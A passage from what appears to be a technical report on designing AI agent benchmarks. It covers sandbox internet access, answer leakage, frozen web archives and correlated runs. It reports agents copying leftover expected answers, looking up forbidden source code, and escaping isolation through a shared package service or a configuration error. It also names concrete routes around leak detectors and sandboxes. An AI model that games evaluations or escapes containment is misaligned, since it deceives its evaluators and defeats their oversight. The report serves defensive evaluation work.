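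Benchmarks also drop tasks because of the risk of leakage. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two because their solutions had become public. Designers can replace those tasks with similar ones whose solutions are unpublished, but a closed sandbox excludes every task that needs a live service, even if the task is new.

A benchmark can keep such tasks by setting network access separately for each one. *SQBench* (2026) turns the network off for 196 tasks and on for the 24 that need retrieval or current information. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also argues that a blanket ban is inappropriate when looking something up is part of the task. But *SQBench* uses the live web, so an agent tested in July 2026 may see different pages from one tested later.

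Task selection also biases comparisons between open and closed sandboxes. Designers of offline benchmarks keep tasks that an agent can complete offline, and internet access helps least on those tasks. This may partly explain why Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor restricted the sandbox, since every task in that benchmark comes with a prepared image and tests that run inside it. The small loss is therefore weak evidence about how much agents would lose on work that depends on finding data, using live services or reading recent research.

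## Can packages, documentation and web pages be supplied without the answers?

Evaluators can give an agent some outside resources without giving it the whole internet. They can build software into the sandbox image, let the agent install packages from a registry, or store documents and web pages before the run. Each option restores some of the gain from internet access, but each can also give the agent the answer.

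In an invented example, version 2.3 of a Python library for reading spreadsheets gets dates before 1900 wrong. A user reports the bug on 1 March, the maintainers fix the code on 20 March, and they release the fix in version 2.4 on 10 April. An evaluator later turns this into a task. The agent gets the library's code as it stood on 1 March, without the later git history, and has to write the fix.

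| Design | What the agent can install | What it can read | How the fix could still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software built into the image | Nothing new | The code from 1 March and the source of other installed packages | A copy of 2.4 in the image by mistake |
| Registry on an allow-list | Any package in any version | The source of anything it installs | Version 2.4 itself |
| Registry limited to 1 March | Any package released by then | The source of those packages, including older releases of the library | A badly chosen date |
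| Stored documentation | Nothing new | The manual for 2.3 | Release notes for 2.4 |
| Frozen web pages | Nothing new | The bug report and earlier discussions | A page captured after 20 March |
| Live search limited to 1 March | Nothing new | Any page that the search engine dates before then | An old page with newer text on it |

### Packages

Building dependencies into the image gives the evaluator the most control. The agent can run the library and its tests, and it can read the source of everything in the image. The fix gets in only if the evaluator puts it there, but this is easy to do by accident. If another package in the image depends on the spreadsheet library, the installer may also fetch version 2.4, which contains the fix. The jq task in Cursor's study had a similar fault.

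Building the images can take little work. For *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote installation commands by hand for 24 popular Python projects, taking about three minutes per project, and scripts did the rest. Predicting what else an agent will try to use takes longer, as the SAT-solver researchers found when their pilot agents looked for tools that weren't there.

If a registry is on the allow-list, the evaluator has less to predict, because the agent can install a test runner or a date-handling package when it turns out to need one. But permitting the registry's address permits every version of every package it serves, including version 2.4 of the library. Python packages usually arrive as readable source code, so installing 2.4 puts the corrected function on the agent's disk. The agent may do this unintentionally, because the installer fetches 2.4 automatically if the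 agent upgrades another package that requires the newest version of the library.

A package registry rarely holds the solution to a hacking puzzle but often holds the fix for a bug in a published library, so it makes sense that CAISI allows package installation only in its hacking tests. Network rules can also miss a hosted search tool, as UK AISI warns in its manual. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found one still available despite a network block and excluded all five affected sets of results.

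An evaluator can keep the fix out by putting a proxy in front of the package registry to hide every file uploaded after 1 March. The agent can still install a version of its test runner that was available on the day of the bug report, but it can't see version 2.4.

The date of the bug report is a safer limit than the main release's version number or the day before that release, provided the proxy checks the upload date of each file and not just its version number. Suppose the maintainers also released version 2.3.1 in late March, with the same fix for users who couldn't upgrade. A rule that allowed everything below 2.4 would let it through. A limit of 9 April, the day before the main release, would admit both 2.3.1 and any trial version of 2.4.

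Older releases can also contain working code. If version 2.3 introduced the bug, version 2.2 still handles the dates correctly. Poolside describes an agent that tried and failed to download an earlier release of astropy, an astronomy library, to see a function before recent changes. Poolside treats this as a search for a reference solution. But a programmer with a real bug could do the same, so it is hard to call this leakage if the evaluation is used to make claims about repairing software.

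A date limit takes more upkeep than an ordinary allow-list because each task needs its own date. Old packages can also fail on new machines. For example, an old release of a machine-learning library may not support the evaluator's GPU, and an agent would then lose time on a problem unrelated to the task.

### When every release contains the answer

A date limit hides the spreadsheet fix because nobody had written it by 1 March. FeatureBench's 200 tasks don't have such a date. To make a task, Zhou and colleagues take a working project, remove an existing feature, and ask the agent to write it again. The project's public releases still contain that feature, including those from before the task was made. A date limit would have to predate the feature to hide it, and the feature may be years older than the rest of the code.

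Zhou and colleagues give agents internet access but no browsing tool. Each task lists forbidden addresses, such as the project's GitHub page. The main remaining risk is that an agent installs the published package and reads the missing feature in its source code. The prompt forbids this. After each run, a program searches the log for text patterns that suggest the agent opened files in Python's library folder, and flags the agent if it finds any.

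This check is easy to run but crude. Python keeps other installed packages in the same folder, so an agent that reads a dependency's source to learn how to call it can trigger a flag. The search also finds only the kinds of access that its designers anticipated. Leakage can't have inflated the published scores much, because the best agent solved only 12.5% of the tasks. A stronger agent's score could be inflated more.

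Hiding the tested package at the registry would prevent the download rather than detect it afterwards, but other packages may need the hidden one. FeatureBench includes tasks from pandas, a widely used library for data tables, and seaborn, a plotting library that depends on pandas. If the registry hid pandas, an agent working on another project couldn't install seaborn. The evaluator would have to choose which package to hide for each task and put any package that needs an exception into the image.

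### When the test needs the blocked site

Blocking a whole website can interfere with the evaluator's own software. After Poolside's agents looked for solutions on GitHub, Poolside tried to block the site from the sandbox. But the harness needed GitHub to install dependencies, both when it set up the agent and when it ran the grader. Agents also had good reasons to use the site, such as reading the source of a library that their code called.

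Harbor now offers separate network rules for set-up, working time and grading, and these would solve the harness's part of the problem. The agent would still lose legitimate material. In the spreadsheet example, blocking GitHub would hide the fix but also the source of any dependency missing from the image.

Poolside found the block effective on the SWE-bench family, whose tasks come directly from public GitHub projects. Some agents then looked for answers in web archives, package registries and the code host Bitbucket, though not all of these attempts succeeded. When tasks are narrow, an allow-list is usually easier to keep complete than a block-list, because it has to include only what the agent needs rather than every place where the answer might be. For open-ended research, nobody can list in advance all the pages that might help.

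Even with a complete list of sources, evaluators would still have to decide which help is acceptable. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, an agent had to figure out how an image-rendering program worked. On a programmer's website, it found a small renderer that had inspired the task but was not a copy of the solution. Poolside did not dismiss this as cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

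### Documentation and papers

Stored documentation is the smallest addition to a closed sandbox. For the spreadsheet bug, the evaluator could include the manual for version 2.3. If the evaluator carelessly saved the newest manual instead, its release notes might show the agent where to look by saying that version 2.4 "corrects the leap-year rule for dates before 1900". Many projects keep the manual in the same repository as the code, so the evaluator can often produce a manual without such hints from the files of 1 March. Adding documentation will probably help only modestly when the library's source is already on disk, as the earlier experiments with documentation suggested.

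Papers matter more for research tasks. A stored survey, like the one used to get the best result in the sycophancy study, is convenient, but the agent then doesn't have to find the relevant papers itself.

An evaluation can let agents search for papers while limiting which ones they can find. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of more than 2,400 research problems from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. Agents search a large collection of scientific papers with tools that return only those from before a set date. The cut-off is 17 October 2024 for two sets of biology questions, and 1 May and 1 June 2025 for two sets of computer-science questions. In another task, agents build a table comparing papers and can search only the papers listed for that problem.

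Bragg and colleagues set each benchmark's cutoff at the date it was created so that later papers wouldn't change the results. The papers that answer the questions remain available, because finding them is part of the task. To test whether an agent could devise a published method for itself, an evaluator would have to set the cutoff before the method was published. This would also exclude unrelated work published after that date, which could matter in a fast-moving field.

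Giving every agent the same collection of papers makes comparisons fairer. Otherwise, as Bragg and colleagues point out, an agent might win because it has a better source of information. But they also removed questions that agents couldn't answer with the supplied tools, so the scores are weak evidence of how well agents do research that depends on papers outside the collection.

### Frozen copies of the web

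The use of frozen web pages is most developed in forecasting tests, because an event's outcome becomes public at a known time. An agent that can read only pages from before that time can't look up the answer. For the spreadsheet bug, the cutoff would likewise be 20 March, when the fix first appeared.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays news from January to March 2026. Agents make and update forecasts on 330 questions about events in that period. They can search 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources, taken from Common Crawl, an organisation that stores copies of web pages. Its news collection keeps each article as it was on the day of capture, so later edits can't reveal the outcome to agents.

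Agents can open only the folders for dates up to the current simulated day. Each time an agent moves to the next day, the harness adds that day's articles. The search tool enforces the same limit, and the sandbox blocks live web search and connections to other sites. To match passages by meaning, Goel and colleagues use a model that finished training in mid-2025, so knowledge of events in 2026 can't influence which articles the search tool ranks first.

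A question can be too easy even when every document in the archive is dated correctly. One draft question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting in April 2026. The agency named Mexico in January, but a model with web search judged that public evidence had already pointed to Mexico the previous November. Goel and colleagues discarded the question. They started with more than 10,000 articles and kept only 330 questions, so choosing tasks is much of the work in this design.

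The archive is fairly cheap to run. Its search tool needs one data-centre GPU, and a single simulation costs about $50 in model use with DeepSeek V4 Pro or about $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. Keeping the archive current is the larger continuing burden, because the evaluator needs new questions and newer articles once models' training data includes early 2026.

A news archive is too narrow for general research. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader system called RetroSearch, built for 89 research tasks such as finding a dataset or checking a claim. RetroSearch runs each of the agent's queries on live Google search and removes every result for which it has no stored page. It then writes new summaries from the stored text and returns the list in Google's format. This works much like an ordinary search, but every page the agent opens is a frozen copy.

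These snapshots take a lot of storage. The typical snapshot held about 15,000 pages for the task of finding a number and about 111,000 for gathering evidence. Bosse and colleagues collected the pages with a program that searched for background on each topic and then generated further searches. They avoided using an agent because one similar to those under test might save only the pages that such agents tend to visit. Common Crawl filled some gaps but lacked most news sites, because they block its crawler.

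RetroSearch also has a subtle leak, because it returns old pages in the order Google ranks them today. In the spreadsheet example, suppose a forum post from February correctly guessed the cause of the bug. After version 2.4 came out, people might have linked to that post, raising it above other guesses from the same month. The agent would see no text from after 1 March, but the order of the results would reflect what people learned later. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this and assume the effect is minimal, but they hadn't measured it.

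Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, raise the same objection and add that live ranking can return different results for the same query. Their benchmark, FABench, includes an archive whose ranking uses only documents from before the forecast date. This removes the leak but makes the search less like Google, and therefore less realistic.

FutureSearch, the company behind RetroSearch, still relies on frozen pages. Its current forecasting benchmark, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions, and FutureSearch evaluated agents on it between June and August 2026. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes the frozen pages as a way to ensure that agents can't look up the answers. They do keep the answers out of the page text if the pages are dated correctly, but the ranking of search results could still give hints.

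Dates don't help when the answer is an old fact, as in BrowseComp's difficult search questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with a fixed set of documents, arguing that commercial search services change without notice and hide how they work, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. The set contains human-checked supporting documents and misleading ones that look relevant, according to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026), which used all 830 *BrowseComp-Plus* questions.

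The fixed document set in *BrowseComp-Plus* has to include the supporting documents, or the agent couldn't solve the task honestly. The set leaves out copies of the benchmark and published solutions, which caused the leaks that Pang and colleagues measured on the original BrowseComp. But because the evaluator has guaranteed that this limited collection contains the evidence, a score may not predict how well an agent searches the whole web.

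Evaluators can also use general-purpose collections. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers free search over two large web crawls, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb. It serves stored text because the live page may have changed or disappeared. For copyright reasons, researchers have to sign a licence agreement before using ClueWeb22. Neither crawl was assembled around particular tasks, so an evaluator has to check that it contains what the agent needs but not the answer.

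### Why date filters on live search leak

An evaluator could avoid storing pages by telling a search engine to return only results from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. They set Google's date filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade each page for information from after that day. They repeated the test with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

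About a third of the pages contained information from after the cut-off. At least one page strongly hinted at the outcome for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one revealed the answer outright for 41% and 55% respectively. These figures are approximate because the grading model's labels matched human labels exactly on only 76% of sampled pages, though most mismatches were between neighbouring grades.

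Search engines usually date a page from when it first appeared, so later changes to the page can get past a date filter. A missile-tracking page from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had no new text, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update, so checking that date as well wouldn't have caught them. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had started by 2024.

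The same thing would happen with the spreadsheet bug. A search limited to 1 March would return the bug report, because the user opened it that day, but the live page would also show the maintainers' reply of 20 March, with a link to the fix.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% on every question scores 0.25. On 93 questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information. With pages that gave strong hints or the answer, it scored 0.108, so nearly all the apparent benefit of search in this experiment came from leaks.

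The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a real agent. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which they had already found a page with the answer, and they gave the model the leaky pages without the dozens of harmless ones that would normally surround them. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

Leaks were more common for older questions. About 46% of pages had later information when the cut-off was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025. A recent cut-off therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Goel and colleagues found a leak when they tried the search service Brave with a simulated date of 30 January 2026. A search for Olympic skiing favourites returned a page dated 9 January whose summary already named the medallists from a race on 8 February.

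An evaluator can instead inspect each live page before the agent sees it. In FABench, a language model removes blocks such as lists of related stories, then judges whether the rest was public before the forecast date. It withholds the whole page if anything remaining is later or the timing is unclear. The model doesn't receive the question or its answer, so it can't favour evidence for one outcome.

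*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar filter for search summaries and full pages. According to Wang and colleagues, this filter does receive the answer. Access to the answer should make relevant leaks easier to recognise, but it can also cause the filter to remove legitimate evidence. In one case, the filter withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast proved correct. If a filter removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones, the agent's evidence becomes misleading.

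Screening every page takes more work than filtering by date. When agents used only screened web search, FABench's reviewer checked 302,561 pages, or about 130 per forecast, and withheld 16% of them. Wang and colleagues had the reviewer check 3,087 pages a second time with more reasoning. It changed its decision on 4.3% of them, and found that 14 pages it had passed the first time revealed later information. If that sample is typical, about 0.6 such pages would get through per forecast. Most would probably be unrelated to the question, but screening can't guarantee that the answer stays hidden.

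### Do frozen and live searches give similar results?

Bosse and colleagues ran each of their agents twice per task with RetroSearch and twice on the live web, and they report comparable performance in the two settings. With only 89 tasks, though, a difference of several points would be hard to detect. They collected all the results within two months so that the live web wouldn't drift far from the stored pages. The results therefore show that a fresh copy can replace the web on these tasks, but performance in the two settings may diverge as the copy ages.

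FABench allows a closer comparison, because Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 287 questions in four settings. They convert the Brier score to an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Compared with no search, the archive alone raised the index by an average of 2.7 points across the eight models, screened web search by 3.5, and the two together by 3.4.

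The gain from the archive comes from access to information, since all its pages predate the outcomes. Screened search added about 0.9 points more, which could come from useful pages that the archive lacks or from leaks that the reviewer missed. If leak-free web search helps at least as much as the archive, leakage added at most about 0.9 points. In El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, leaky pages improved scores by about 16 points on the same scale. The questions and models differ, but a gain of that size from "date-limited" search should make an evaluator suspect leakage.

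The archive has gaps that the averages don't show. In technology, health and culture, models gained about 1.7 to 3.5 points from the archive and 4.0 to 6.3 when they also had screened web search. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of these questions ask whether a planned product launch, drug approval or film release will happen on time. The best evidence is on the websites of companies and regulators, which a news archive may not include. Organisations also update these pages after the event, so the extra gain needs a closer check for leaks.

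### When live resources change

Frozen copies also protect a test from drift, which happens when outside resources change after the designers finish a task. An early Terminal-Bench task required agents to download a video from YouTube. Terminal-Bench (2025) reports that YouTube kept changing its defences against automated visitors, so an agent could pass one day and fail the next with the same solution.

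Storing a task's image doesn't keep the task from changing if it still uses the live internet. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with fixed images, but nine of its 89 tasks had outside dependencies that later changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports repairs to these and 19 other tasks in version 2.1. Of those 19, eight had too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests.

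The largest gain from the repairs was 12.1 points, or about 11 tasks, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Drift can account for at most 10 of those points, because only nine tasks were affected by it, and the announcement doesn't give a separate figure for them. The ranking of agents changed much less than their scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions in *Benchmarks as Software* and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. A broken task tends to hurt every agent, so it distorts estimates of what agents can do more than comparisons between them.

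Drift can also spoil a comparison between open and closed sandboxes. Suppose the closed sandbox uses a working copy of a dependency stored in the spreadsheet task's image, while the open sandbox fetches the latest version from the registry at the start of each run. If the latest version drops a function the library needs, the agent fails in the open sandbox and succeeds in the closed one. Access then appears harmful, although the evaluator has compared two versions of the dependency. Starting both sandboxes with the same stored versions would fix this, but running them in the same week would not.

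Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show whether old scores still count after a repair. A change to the first number means evaluators must run the agents again, for example because the tasks, tools or data have changed. A change to the second means they need only regrade the old runs, and a change to the third means the old results still stand. Locking a dependency to one version so that it stops updating changes the third number. Replacing live web access with a frozen copy would change the first, because it affects what the agent can find.

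## What changes when agents can write to storage that others read?

Package registries and frozen web pages give an agent material from outside the test. Research groups also keep logs and half-trained models on a shared file system, whereas a closed sandbox doesn't keep them between runs. Groups use a shared results board to see which method performs best, and they share caches of datasets and packages so that nobody has to download the same files twice.

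Testing an agent without any of this can measure how well it begins a project, but not how well it takes over one already under way.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) measured a version of this loss in programming. Each of the 60 tasks spans three sessions on the same project. The agent learns a fact in the first two sessions, such as a reviewer's demand for an exact marker in the code, and needs it to pass the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 21 of 180 attempts (12%) without notes from the earlier sessions, and 89 (49%) with a word-for-word record of the relevant events. Eighteen of the 21 passes without notes came from six tasks that turned out not to need them. Singh chose facts that an agent couldn't guess, so the loss in ordinary programming is probably smaller.

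### What ten agents lost without their shared record

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in machine-learning research. Ten agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, worked on Parameter Golf, a contest in which entrants have ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs to train the best language model that fits in 16 MB. Each agent specialized in one part of the training recipe, such as the optimizer or the tokenizer, and submitted code changes for trial. A separate program measured the results. For each trial, a shared record stored the idea, the code change, the score and the reason for any failure.

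Each working session started with a blank memory. An agent therefore knew about earlier trials, including its own, mainly from the record.

For a comparison run, Ning and colleagues cut agents off from the record. They removed the leaderboard and the summaries of earlier trials from the prompt, took away the tools for reading earlier versions of the code, and blocked shell commands that tried to open the record's files. The block was necessary because, in a run with the record available, 57.9% of the shell commands that the researchers could analyse were aimed at those files. Agents in the comparison run still had their background notes, the best code so far and its score.

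The score is in bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The starting recipe scored 1.0810. Each run in the table had 200 trials:

| Agents | Record of earlier trials | Improvements found | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | Yes | 16 | 1.0731 |
| Ten identical agents | Yes | 10 | 1.0745 |
| One agent | Yes, of its own trials | 14 | 1.0754 |
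| Ten specialists | No | 3 | 1.0774 |

Without the record, the specialists achieved less than half of the reduction and found nothing new in their last 125 trials. Ning and colleagues point to the ten-minute limit on evaluation. The best recipe already took almost the full ten minutes, and agents could learn this only from the record. Without it, 61.5% of trials ran over the limit, compared with 19.0% with it. Repeated ideas don't explain the difference, since near-duplicates made up 2% of proposals with or without the record.

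That can't be the whole explanation, because the ten identical agents had the record and still ran over the limit in 59.0% of trials. But if the time limit was a large part of the problem, an evaluator could recover some of the loss by stating in the prompt how little time is left.

The single agent, with a record of only its own trials, found almost as many improvements as the ten specialists, which suggests that much of the loss came from forgetting rather than from working alone. It took about 88 hours to run its 200 trials, while the specialists finished theirs in about 11.

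Ning and colleagues report one run for each arrangement, so chance may account for some of the differences. Repeating the runs takes a lot of compute, since 200 trials can use up to about 530 H100 hours.

### Why 100 runs can count as nine

Sharing a record makes trials depend on one another. In the specialists' run, Ning and colleagues could trace 12 improvements to an earlier trial in the same run, and 10 of these built on another specialist's work. A research team should build on its members' work in this way, but an evaluator then can't treat the trials as independent measurements.

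Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem. Let n be the number of runs and ρ the correlation between the results of any two of them. If ρ is 0, the runs are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all succeed or fail together. The variance of the average result is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single result. Independent runs would give σ² / n. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average:

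effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 runs with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 100 / 10.9, or about 9. If half the runs succeed, the margin of error is about 32 percentage points, compared with 10 for independent runs. Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 would only raise the effective size to 9.9, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

Splitting the storage helps much more. Suppose the evaluator divides the 100 runs into ten groups of ten and gives each group its own store. If the correlation within a group is still 0.1, each group counts as about 5.3 independent runs, and all ten together count as about 53.

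Separate groups are also necessary for estimating ρ. If every run uses the same store, a useful early discovery raises all the later scores together, and the evaluator can't distinguish this from a more capable agent. The formula is only approximate for shared storage because it assumes the same correlation between every pair of runs, whereas each run can read only what earlier runs wrote.

Results can be correlated even if no run reads another's output. Singh's 180 attempts consisted of three attempts at each of 60 tasks, and an agent that passes a task once is likely to pass it again. Singh therefore treats the task as the unit of analysis. For the agent with word-for-word notes, this gives a 95% range of 38% to 62%. Treating the attempts as independent would have given about 42% to 57%. About 67 independent attempts would produce the wider range, so the repeats added little information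 about how the agent would do on new tasks.

Shared faults have a similar effect. Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together, for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

The same caution applies to the comparison of 16 improvements with 3. A difference that large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time if all 400 trials were independent, but they came from only two teams. To estimate how the record affects a team, the comparison has just one team on each side.

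### Is it a team's score or an agent's?

Suppose an agent working alone has a 5% chance of solving a task. An evaluator runs it 100 times in sequence, with storage that every run can read and write. Once a run solves the task, it saves the answer, and every later run copies it. On average, about 81 of the 100 runs will pass. It would be badly wrong to report 81% as a single agent's success rate, because nearly all of those passes come from leaked answers.

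If the evaluator meant to test a team, the copying is legitimate, but the 100 runs together produce only one result, whether the team solved the task. To measure how reliably teams solve it, the evaluator needs more teams, each with its own storage.

A high team score doesn't show that working together helped, either. If 100 agents worked on this task with no contact, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one solved it. Anthropic calls the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. A fair test of collaboration compares the team with the same number of separate agents, as the sycophancy study did when it removed the team's forum.

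Notes about failures are harder to classify than finished answers. An agent that reads "the obvious method runs out of memory" still has to find a method that works, but it avoids a mistake it might have made alone. Such a note is also leakage if the score is meant to measure one agent starting from scratch. If the score is meant to measure an agent joining an existing project, the note is part of the task, and every agent being compared should get the same notes.

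### Answers left behind by earlier runs

Sharing can also happen by accident, as when Claude, in Anthropic's internal tests, read the git history of earlier attempts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a more extreme case from a system that reviews contracts. The agents had file tools, and their workspaces still held results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Agents found the files and copied the answers word for word.

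On a set of 47 contract cases, runs that used the saved answers scored 100%, while the same system scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox. Across six sets of cases, these runs always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

The 31.9-point difference on the contract cases can't be attributed to leakage alone, because the clean sandbox also lacked the tools. Honest use of the tools may have raised scores. Removing them also left agents in at least one clean test stuck trying to call the missing tools until Wahi changed the prompt. A better comparison would have deleted the saved results and left the tools in place.

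A mistake in the test revealed the copying. One of the 47 expected answers treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation of the contract rules. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet every run with a perfect score gave it.

Singh found a similar exposure by auditing *DreamBench-SWE* before relying on its results. In the first version, agents could read files outside their task folder. The model that processed their notes between sessions could run from the benchmark's main folder, which contained the hidden tests and reference solutions. The audit showed that the answers were accessible, but not that an agent had used them. Singh still discarded the results as evidence and reran the experiment.

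### Keeping runs apart

For the new runs, Singh started a separate container for each call to the agent. The agent could write only to its task folder, and the container did not include the hidden tests, solutions or logs. Singh then tested the isolation by placing a file outside the container and confirming that neither the agent nor the note-processing model could read it.

The new container kept network access because the agent software ran inside it and had to contact OpenAI's model. Singh therefore claims only that the agent couldn't reach the benchmark's files, not that it was cut off from outside information. The container also lacked Python, so agents couldn't run the project's tests on their own code. This affected every version of the agent equally, but it makes the absolute scores a poor guide to how well the agents would do with a programmer's usual tools.

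Runs can safely share large inputs such as datasets, papers and installed packages if agents can read them but not change them. FutureSim's news archive works this way. A read-only folder stops agents from leaving notes for one another, but they can still read any answers already in it, so the evaluator has to check the contents before the run.

Wiping the workspace after each run removes the results saved there, but not anything the agent wrote to a database, package cache or memory service outside it. Singh gives each combination of model, condition, random seed, run and project its own memory store, so that notes from one condition can't help another. Restoring everything from the same image and refilling caches take time, though read-only copies of the large files avoid most of the repeated downloads.

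An isolation system also needs a rule for what to do when it fails. Singh's harness records an error and does not run the agent. On computers that can't support its main sandbox, Ning and colleagues' software turns the sandbox off and relies on a filter that blocks commands for writing or deleting files. The experiment can then continue, but the filter has to catch every command that could do harm. Stopping is safer when a test's scores depend on isolation.

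When sharing is part of the test, the evaluator can route it through one logged channel. Ning and colleagues' specialist agents could write files only in their own folders. An agent could add to the shared record only by submitting a trial, and the harness then entered the measured score. Agents could read about one another's work but couldn't post a false score or alter an old entry.

The evaluator can also use the log to trace which agent each idea came from. Each submission included a short description in the agent's own words. An agent could still have used that description to pass on an answer, but the log would have recorded the message.

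### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI agents meant to be isolated used a shared package service to exchange information and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

According to OpenAI's technical report, the package service let agents install software without contacting public registries directly and made installation more reliable. Many evaluators use a registry proxy for the same reasons, so the incident is relevant to them too. Evaluators have to treat any service that several sandboxes can reach as part of the sandbox's boundary.

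OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so that a failure in one doesn't let the code escape. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. High-risk runs cannot have direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored web pages when a task needs them. OpenAI still allows agents to cooperate and trains them to divide up work through an approved tool.

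OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring agents more widely, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

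Sandboxing can't account for all of this delay, because OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. By then OpenAI had moved to a stricter design. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models in training use an "offline world" of stored web material instead of the live internet, and that only authorized agents may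 communicate. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still use it.

Before restarting, OpenAI had its own agents attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the agents found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and a way to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed flaws in the virtual machines and expanded its monitoring to check for attempts to collaborate, so it no longer relies on the barriers alone to keep runs separate.

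## Can evaluators leave access open and catch cheating afterwards?

OpenAI responded to its incidents by restricting the sandbox further. An evaluator could instead leave internet access on, tell the agent what it may not do, review the transcript after the run and penalise any violation. The agent could then read documentation, install libraries and search the literature as a researcher would, and the evaluator wouldn't have to predict which addresses it will need. A reviewer can also draw distinctions that a network filter can't, such as between two datasets on the same website. PostTrainBench already works roughly this way, using an AI judge.

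Leaving access open and catching cheating afterwards depends on reviewers recognising violations. ProgramBench tried this and gave it up, partly because its reviewers often disagreed.

### ProgramBench's trial with the internet on

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a trial in which four models attempted ProgramBench's tasks with unrestricted internet access but were still instructed not to cheat. Nine AI judges, three copies each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, independently read the full command history of each run. Using three different models limited the influence of any one model's biases. The judges checked whether the agent had obtained the original program's source code or submitted a thin wrapper around that program. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

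By this rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. Most violations were source-code lookups. Some agents copied the project from GitHub, while others downloaded it with a package manager, as they would an ordinary library.

The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models that cheated often, with the most disagreement over Opus 4.6, whose methods tended to be subtler. Yang and colleagues summarise the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

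kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all 786 runs the judges reviewed, kappa was 0.57, which researchers usually call moderate. It was only 0.16 for GPT-5 mini, even though the judges cleared nearly all of its runs. When one verdict is very common, judges mostly agree by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low.

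In one disputed run, Sonnet 4.6 had to rebuild handlr, a program originally written in Rust. The agent opened the local cache where Rust's package manager keeps downloaded libraries and read the source code of several that it planned to use. Five judges called this a source-code lookup. The other four considered it legitimate because the code came from other people's libraries, not from handlr.

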